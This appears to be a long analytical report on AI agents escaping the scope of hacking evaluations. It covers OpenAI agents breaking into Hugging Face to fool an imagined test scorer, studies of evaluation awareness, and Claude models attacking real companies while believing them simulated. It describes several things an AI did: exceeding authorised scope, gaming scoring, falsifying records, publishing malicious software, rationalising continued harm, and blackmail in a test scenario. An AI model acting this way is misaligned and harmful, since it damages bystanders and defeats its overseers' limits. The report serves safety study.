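| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and ask the company to cancel them. | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them. |
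| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own test was the source. | |

The intrusion was large. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face's computers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers was much smaller. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, and had left the public models alone.

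### What Hugging Face could see

The intrusion at Hugging Face came from a developer testing its own models with the safeguards off, but the defenders had not worked this out by 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that they knew an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and suspected that somebody had built it on software for security research. They did not know which model was behind it. They considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and a freely available model that had none.

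The company was right to report the intrusion to law enforcement. Someone had in fact broken into its systems without permission, taken credentials and read private data. The only doubts were about who had done it and why. OpenAI could not authorise the intrusion, just as the Michigan Democrats could not authorise a test of the national committee. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US computer fraud law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

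Some of the evidence suggested that a test was behind the intrusion. The intruder had shown a strong interest in tests of hacking and little in anything a thief could sell, and Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. But a foreign intelligence service might also want to know how American companies test their models, and an intruder who wanted to implicate OpenAI could have planted the server name. Together, these clues gave the defenders a good reason to call OpenAI, but not to relax their response to the intrusion.

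Hugging Face also said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. Its methods did match, but the prediction was mostly about criminals and spies. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. That restraint looks wise in hindsight. Schneier thinks the same intrusion would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. In 1998, a gateway in the Emirates and the timing of an attack were enough to make officials suspect Iraq.

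### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had better information than Hugging Face but took longer to understand what was happening. On 27 June its monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. The staff on call correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but wrongly concluded that there was no need to stop it. The test was authorised, but not to take over OpenAI's internal services, which the agents had begun to do the day before. This was a missed attack in the terms of the opening section, and the staff missed it because the activity really did come from a test.

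Deconfliction has to establish whether the activity comes from a known test and whether that test is staying within its scope. Banks have a control team to monitor scope. OpenAI concedes in its report that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered.

The discovery on 20 July came almost by chance. While investigating what it took to be a separate problem on its own network, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked for them to be cancelled. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. The two companies then compared their records and found that two credentials, OpenAI's server name and an outside account the agents had used for storage all matched. A bank's control team usually makes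 the same comparison while the test is still running, but these companies made it a week after Hugging Face had removed the agents.

The outside experts interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) did not object to the test itself. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called it "totally normal" but said OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world altogether. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had not contained or monitored the agents particularly well.

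### What the agents knew

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examine why the agents turned a test of hacking skill into an attack on a stranger. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

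Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are like this. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on the internal service. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models broke in to get the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think that most agents cared more about how the test would be scored. These agents had worked out the hidden answers within hours, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted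 solutions or records of other attempts. When the investigators had each agent's main motive classified, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though the two were often hard to separate.

OpenAI was not using such a scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks, so they attacked Hugging Face to get around an obstacle that did not exist.

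The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that breaking into outside systems went beyond the task, but carried on because the task was impossible and the others were doing it too. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part, and one that kept using its stolen access but avoided rebooting or deleting anything. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. This was therefore not a simulation error like those at Anthropic, where agents mistook real companies for part of an exercise.

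These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and did not check its classification of motives in detail. About 7% of the records contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds is stronger than the percentages, because it rests partly on statements that anyone can read.

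Experts disagree about whether to call such agents "rogue". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what it was asked and had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits behaviour that went so far beyond what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal. The defenders at Hugging Face could not have settled this from their logs, and the answer would not have changed what they had to do that weekend.

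### When the safeguards stop the defender

After the break-in, Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the intruder's thousands of actions with leading commercial AI models, which refused. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, the models that refused included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The responders had to submit the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

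The safeguards faced the same problem as a network's defender. In this case, their refusals hindered the wrong side, because OpenAI had turned such protections off for the attacking agents while they still applied to the defenders at full strength.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The model finished in hours work that would normally have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model of their own before they need one. It did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

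A provider can't trust everyone who claims to be a defender, since the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign made much the same claim to Claude. It can check who its customers are beforehand, because a list of approved defenders, like a bank's control team, is useful only if it exists before the alarm. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider use of its models, but only after the incident.

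### What would a counterattack have hit?

In August 2014 the journalist James Bamford reported in *Wired* on MonsterMind, an NSA programme that Snowden had described to him. It was supposed to recognise the start of a foreign cyberattack, block it and strike back without a person making the decision. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries, so the programme might retaliate against an innocent party. The NSA has not confirmed that MonsterMind could strike back, and the claim rests mainly on Snowden's word.

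The evidence for milder automatic responses is better. NSA documents that Buchanan cites describe a system that by 2011 was blocking 28 categories of threat on the networks it protected. It could also slow an intrusion or make it seem to have succeeded. Other NSA equipment on the internet could respond to a warning by redirecting traffic or sending malicious code to a target.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through other people's systems and accounts. They hijacked a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online, and they used a storage account on another company's platform after its owner's password had leaked. They also used the accounts of Hugging Face's own users and passed some of their messages through Hugging Face's own site. If Hugging Face had had a defender agent that struck back at whatever was attacking it, the agent would have hit the Modal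 customer first and the owner of the storage account next. A thorough counterattack would also have hit Hugging Face's users and then Hugging Face itself.

The calculation in the second section charged the agent for striking back only if the episode turned out to be a test. Here the attack was real, and striking back would still have hit a bystander. The agent therefore also needs to know how likely it is that the machine it can see belongs to the attacker. Call that probability a, the harm to a bystander H and the loss that a successful strike would prevent G. Striking back is worthwhile only if

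a > H / (G + H)

With the earlier figures, H is 50 and G is 1 once the defender has isolated its own machines, so the agent would have to be 98% sure. More evidence that the attack is real does not raise a. Even if the defenders at Hugging Face had been certain that they were under attack, the machine they saw would still have belonged to somebody else.

The company shut the agents out, replaced the credentials they had taken and got Modal to cut them off from the hijacked program. In the process, it recovered some of the agents' logs from that program and based its reconstruction of the attack on them. A counterattack that wiped the machine could have destroyed those logs. In 1998, the FBI similarly got computer records by asking Harvard, one of the places the teenagers' traffic had passed through. An automatic defender might have attacked the university's computers instead.

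## How well can AI models recognise that they are being tested?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and that Hugging Face was not part of it. Other models have been less sure whether they were being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model says it has noticed. Most people who measure it are testers, who worry that a model will behave better than usual once it recognises a test. With a defender agent, the greater worry is that it will mistake a real emergency for a test.

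### Asking, listening and looking inside

The simplest method is to show a model the transcript of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test or real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in that study were an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The imaginary detector in the second section, which misjudged a quarter of tests and a quarter of attacks, has an AUROC of about 0.83. With bell curves of the same shape, a detector scoring 0.95 would still misjudge about 12% of each.

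A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested might not have considered the question unprompted. Asking can also make the model more suspicious, although this does not affect the AUROC if suspicion rises equally for every transcript. A model with something to hide could also lie, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether models answer honestly.

Researchers can instead read what a model writes while it works, especially its reasoning, and count how often it mentions that it might be in a test. This method misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and it works badly when the reasoning is hidden. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no such remarks from GPT-5, but the researchers could not see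 its reasoning. A remark can also be weak evidence that a model believes it is being tested, since the models in the study often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if everything were real.

The remaining method is to look inside the model with a *linear probe*. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as real use and the other as a test, for example by telling the model that it is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers subtracted the activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other, then averaged the 16 differences. This average gives a direction in the space of activations,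 and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

A probe can find a distinction that the model never mentions, but using one requires access to the model's internals, which most outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. A probe may also respond to something else that differs between tests and ordinary conversations, such as their format. A distinction that researchers can read from the activations may also have no influence on what the model does.

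Heidari and colleagues tried their probes on six open-weight models. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, though at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than chance. Yet another model, acting as judge, found no expressed suspicion of a test in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with expressed suspicion, never above 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did as well as the probe. A lack of expressed suspicion is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test.

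### Better benchmarks

*EvalDetectBench* updates Needham's method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions with two possible answers and, for each model, chose up to five that best brought out its ability. A transcript's score is the share of those questions for which the model picks the answer that means "test". Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

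The wording of the question made a surprising difference. On two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, because a test can consist of useful work, but it makes little sense to say that the model has a single belief about such a transcript.

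Li and colleagues also found a flaw in how such benchmarks use real conversations. Public collections mix the writing of many models, and a judge may react to the writer's style. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most lifelike. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A model's result therefore depends partly on which models wrote the conversations, and the effect is large enough to change the models' ranking.

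Their correction rescales the scores of real conversations so that each model family's scores have the same average and spread as those of the judge's own family. The rescaled score makes up only a tenth of the final score because some groups are small. In six models, the correction brought the AUROC closer to its value when all the real conversations came from the model's own family. The scores from 0.76 to 0.89 are uncorrected. Replacing up to the last nine messages of a conversation with the judge's own writing did not remove the bias.

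### Which clues give a test away?

A conversation from a public collection differs from a test in topic, length and tone, so we can't tell from a high AUROC which difference the model used. Souly and colleagues separated clues in the *task* from clues in the *environment*, meaning the users, files and tools around the task.

Researchers started with logs of staff at their own institute using Claude Code, a coding assistant. They summarised each real task and gave the summary to a model to carry out, while a second model played the user and made up the tools' responses. The real and simulated versions had much the same task but different environments. When three Claude models were shown one real and one simulated version and asked to pick the test, two did worse than chance and the third was right 62% of the time.

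The models did much better when the simulated task was one of the institute's sabotage scenarios, although the simulated environment was the same as before. In these scenarios, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to spoil safety research, some of which would change the model itself. The models often explained their choice by citing the sensitive situation and high stakes.

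Testers can remove many clues from the environment. Souly and colleagues started with Petri, a public testing tool that sometimes gives a model suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake responses or users who don't behave like people. Their version copies the tools and behaviour of the real Claude Code, and in direct comparisons Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it less test-like than the original 74% of the time. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), test builders still need to avoid inconsistent data and tool responses.

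Models can also recognise a particular test from its questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was taking BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, worked out which test it was, and decrypted the answers.

Clues in the task are much harder to remove when the task is an emergency. Almost every model that has found evidence of a murder plot in its user's email, or watched an intruder approach the controls of a power station, was being tested, so it is reasonable for a model to suspect a test in these situations. Suppose testers invent 99 such emergencies for every real one. A model that calls all of them tests is right 99% of the time, but it misses the only emergency in which somebody can get hurt. Its AUROC on these emergencies is 0.5, because it gives the real one the same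 score as the invented ones.

Souly and colleagues argue that if real use contained the same tasks, models would be just as suspicious there, so the test would still represent real use fairly. But that suspicion could harm people in a real emergency, because a model might dismiss it as a test. This is an inference, since the case study included no real emergencies, but Claude models did mistake real companies for part of an exercise in 2026.

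### The newest models

Developers now report evaluation awareness in *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra write the next turn, and simulated the tools' responses. Apollo Research ran separate tests of deception and sabotage. The table shows how often models mentioned a possible test in each setting, alongside AISI's figures. Because the three organisations counted in different ways, only figures from the same setting are comparable.

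| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding tasks, continued in simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| AISI's simulated AI research, with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 17.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |

Apollo's figure rose to 50.6% when Astra's reasoning effort was set to its maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

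In the original coding conversations, only 0.76% of runs contained signs of evaluation awareness. Several models had produced those conversations, so Astra's habits may account for part of the difference. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

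*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that in each of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examines the model's internal states, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly they show the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that treating it as a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema's main complaint, which is fair, is that Anthropic's system card includes little about what the model would have chosen otherwise.

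Chinese models have quickly caught up in recognising tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in several models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such models had shown almost none of it a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

### Does a model that suspects a test behave differently?

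In one scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which it described the situation as a test.

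This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. What the model said determined which group each run fell into, and whatever led it to call the scenario a test may also have made it more cautious. The scenario became less useful with later models. Anthropic said it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios in the set as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

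Experimenters can get better evidence about cause by controlling what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took a few days and covered a single task, very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to dismiss as noise.

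Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning models behaved much the same after saying that they were being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, 2026, as described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). If Fable 5.2 really is more sensitive than Fable 5.1, both results could be correct for the models they cover.

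Researchers can also change a model's suspicion by *steering* its activations. While the model writes, they add the direction that a linear probe has found, which pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, or subtract it to push the other way. When Heidari and colleagues steered towards "test", the average score for suspicious remarks, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by about 0.2 in one model and 1.5 in another. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, even though it predicted the remarks poorly. Strong steering also impaired the models, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing.

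Hua and colleagues (2025) used steering to change a model's actions as well as its remarks. They first trained the model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. When they then steered its activations towards real use, it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This shows that steering can work on behaviour the researchers had trained into the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem on models without such training, in which steering changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues instead edited the models' reasoning, and found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly.

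One reason for the mixed directions may be that a model that suspects a test could behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI warns in its card that apparent carelessness can come from a model wrongly believing that it is in a toy environment. Risk-taking is the more dangerous effect in a defender agent, which might cut off a hospital's servers because it believes no patients depend on them.

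AISI ran into this difficulty when it tested Astra for the same card. In simulated hacking exercises whose instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in them, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company.

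OpenAI also checked whether suspicion of being tested explained why Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding simulation. After it excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The improvement therefore isn't explained by suspicion that appeared in the models' reasoning, though it could still be explained by suspicion that didn't appear there.

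In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, Claude's ability to recognise a test would matter much less. The result for Fable 5.2 suggests that training has not yet achieved it.

### From a good average to a single case

An AUROC of 0.89 summarises performance over hundreds of transcripts, most of which are easier to classify than a possible attack. A model that recognises every school maths problem as a test can still score well even if it misclassifies the ambiguous transcripts. The model also judges each transcript after it is complete, and its answer has no consequences, whereas an agent has to decide partway through, perhaps after two suspicious events.

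A model that correctly judges whether it is being tested may still act wrongly. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, and that a model can be good at one and bad at another. A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that spots an alignment test but concludes that the testers reward following every instruction, when they want it to refuse dangerous ones. In some scenarios, OpenAI's researchers found the reasoning so convoluted that they could not tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

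These benchmarks also differ from a defender agent's task because they measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested. When a bank hires a red team, the red team is testing the bank, and the agent on duty is in real use on servers with real customers. An agent with perfect evaluation awareness would correctly conclude that its surroundings were real, but it still would not know whether the person logged in as the accounts clerk was a thief.

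## What did AI agents do when they took real systems for a simulation?

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations in four incidents during hacking exercises. The models mistook the systems they had found on the internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic has a record of what the models did and wrote, and it can restart a model from any point in that record, so it can study these errors more closely than anyone can study a human hacker's mistake.

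### An exercise with an open connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four incidents. Each happened in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. One outside company had built all the exercises. The prompts described a fictional situation and told the model that it had no internet access. In fact, the practice machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as testers usually do, but the models had been through their normal safety training.

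Anthropic searched for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth among runs that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

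### The four incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with almost the same name. It saw that the real company's website was real and that the records belonged to real users, but still assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user data, deleted an account and stopped only when it lost access. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs, though less aggressively.

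Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another invented company. A document there told employees to install a piece of software from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, but nobody had published anything under that name. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under the name and wait for the company to install it, which may have been the solution the designers intended. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. About 1,300 actions later, it had found a working free email service and published the package.

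Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's PyPI package, probably all of them scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another one when the session timed out.

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The exercise automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, the model reached the internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, on whether it was the real internet. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook the machines at neighbouring addresses for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a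 real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In the earliest incident, in January, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model realised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found a stranger's machine on the internet, took it for part of the exercise, broke in and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

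### How Mythos 5 argued itself out of a correct judgement

Mythos 5 nearly stopped before doing any harm. When it tried to register with PyPI, it noticed protection against automated sign-ups and remarked that this seemed like the real internet. It next reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then became fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

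One of Mythos 5's two reasons for thinking it was in a simulation was that it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' certificates, which prove a site's identity. The certificates were genuine. An unfamiliar authority is some evidence of a simulation, because people who build sealed networks often issue their own certificates. But it is weaker evidence for a language model, whose knowledge ends with its training data, than for a human expert who keeps up with changes in the field.

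Mythos 5's other reason for thinking it was in a simulation was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had set them for the exercise. But people use a model after its training data ends, so a correct clock will normally show a later date than the model expects. The date was no more likely in a simulation than in reality, so it should not have changed the model's estimate of whether it was in one.

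The internal research model checked whether its environment was real by comparing a certificate with the published details of the genuine one. They matched exactly, but the model later found a reason to discount the match. Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically, and it came to interpret most new evidence as part of a simulation. When scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. When it needed money, it assumed the payment service was simulated and wondered whether the service had a button for pretending to pay.

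It was reasonable for an agent to start by believing that the internet was simulated. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or about 1 in 23,500, had ended in a real break-in. An agent that knew only this would have put the chance that its target was real well below 1 in 1,001, the threshold from the second section for leaving a target alone. The right starting figure was probably higher, since a connection can be open without the model attacking anyone through it. But even starting from 1 in 23,500, three independent clues, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would have raised the chance to about 1 in 870, which is above the threshold.

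These clues can prove only so much, because a faithful enough simulation would produce them too. But that possibility would have kept the agent below the threshold only if more than about 4% of exercises had included a replica with working email providers, payment services and strangers' websites. Testers seem unlikely to have gone to that much trouble. The internal research model's explanation for what it saw, a sealed copy of the whole internet, was even less likely.

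### Anthropic changes its mind

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. It said the false briefing had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It also found it somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop on its own.

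In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought that the models had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that they had recklessly continued the task even when this could do harm. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the July incidents.

In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs that the original had received during the incident, one at a time, and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and had not considered the question in the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model. Fresh copies judged 66% of its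 evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the original while it was debating the matter.

These gaps probably overstate the bias. The fresh copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a good reason to discount signs that the systems were real. The researchers also asked the copies a direct question, while Mythos 5 was working on a task. Showing the copies the original prompt along with each output would make the comparison fairer.

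Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package it was close to zero. Evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating throughout, so an unbiased reasoner should have acknowledged the possibility more often over time.

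Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. Even 1% is ten times the threshold in the earlier example, so Mythos 5 should have stopped if it meant what it said.

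### Replaying the decisions with different evidence

A model's stated beliefs may not drive its actions. Anthropic therefore studied the actions directly by editing the records, restarting the models from important moments and counting what they did. The rates below are comparable only within the same model.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Used or attacked the real site in 69% of replays |
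| | Registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| | Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly always just reading |
| | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays |
| | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| | Plain statement that the machine is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
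| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| | Fictional name in place of the real company's | 0% |
| | Its reasoning made to begin with a statement that the company is real | 100% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead as often as before. In one replay it said that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Telling it plainly that the machine was real did stop it from publishing the package there, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

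The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be mostly luck. When restarted from the same moment, it usually carried on. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, independent of earlier stretches, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent. If they are strongly linked, the model might carry on indefinitely.

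When Anthropic added an instruction that this model could end a broken task without a penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6, which tried to give up eight times, would probably have done the same if given that instruction.

Anthropic also tested reminders that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

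### Looking inside the models

The researchers also looked for signs that the models knew what they wrote was false. Their main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the tool's paragraph indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing to suggest it. In about 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising.

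This is weak evidence because the tool's output can be false. A paragraph about "building a justification for continuing" may also describe only the text the model was writing, which was an argument for continuing. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. They do not show that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real companies and lied about it.

### Would other models have done the same?

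Anthropic gave several models the record of Mythos 5's run up to the moment it committed to its plan, and looked at what each did next. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them. But in replays that started after the internal research model had begun to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always continued the attack.

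The researchers then built complete simulations of exercises that a model could solve only by leaving the stated scope. They ran each model 150 times and measured the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The share was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. The lowest was 12%, for Sonnet 5.

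Whenever a model did something severely harmful in these runs, it had stated that its surroundings were fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but took the people for bots or actors. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and a model that attacks for that reason might leave a real company alone, as the last section noted about GPT-6 Astra. The simulation software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, and the comparison between models is more informative than any single percentage.

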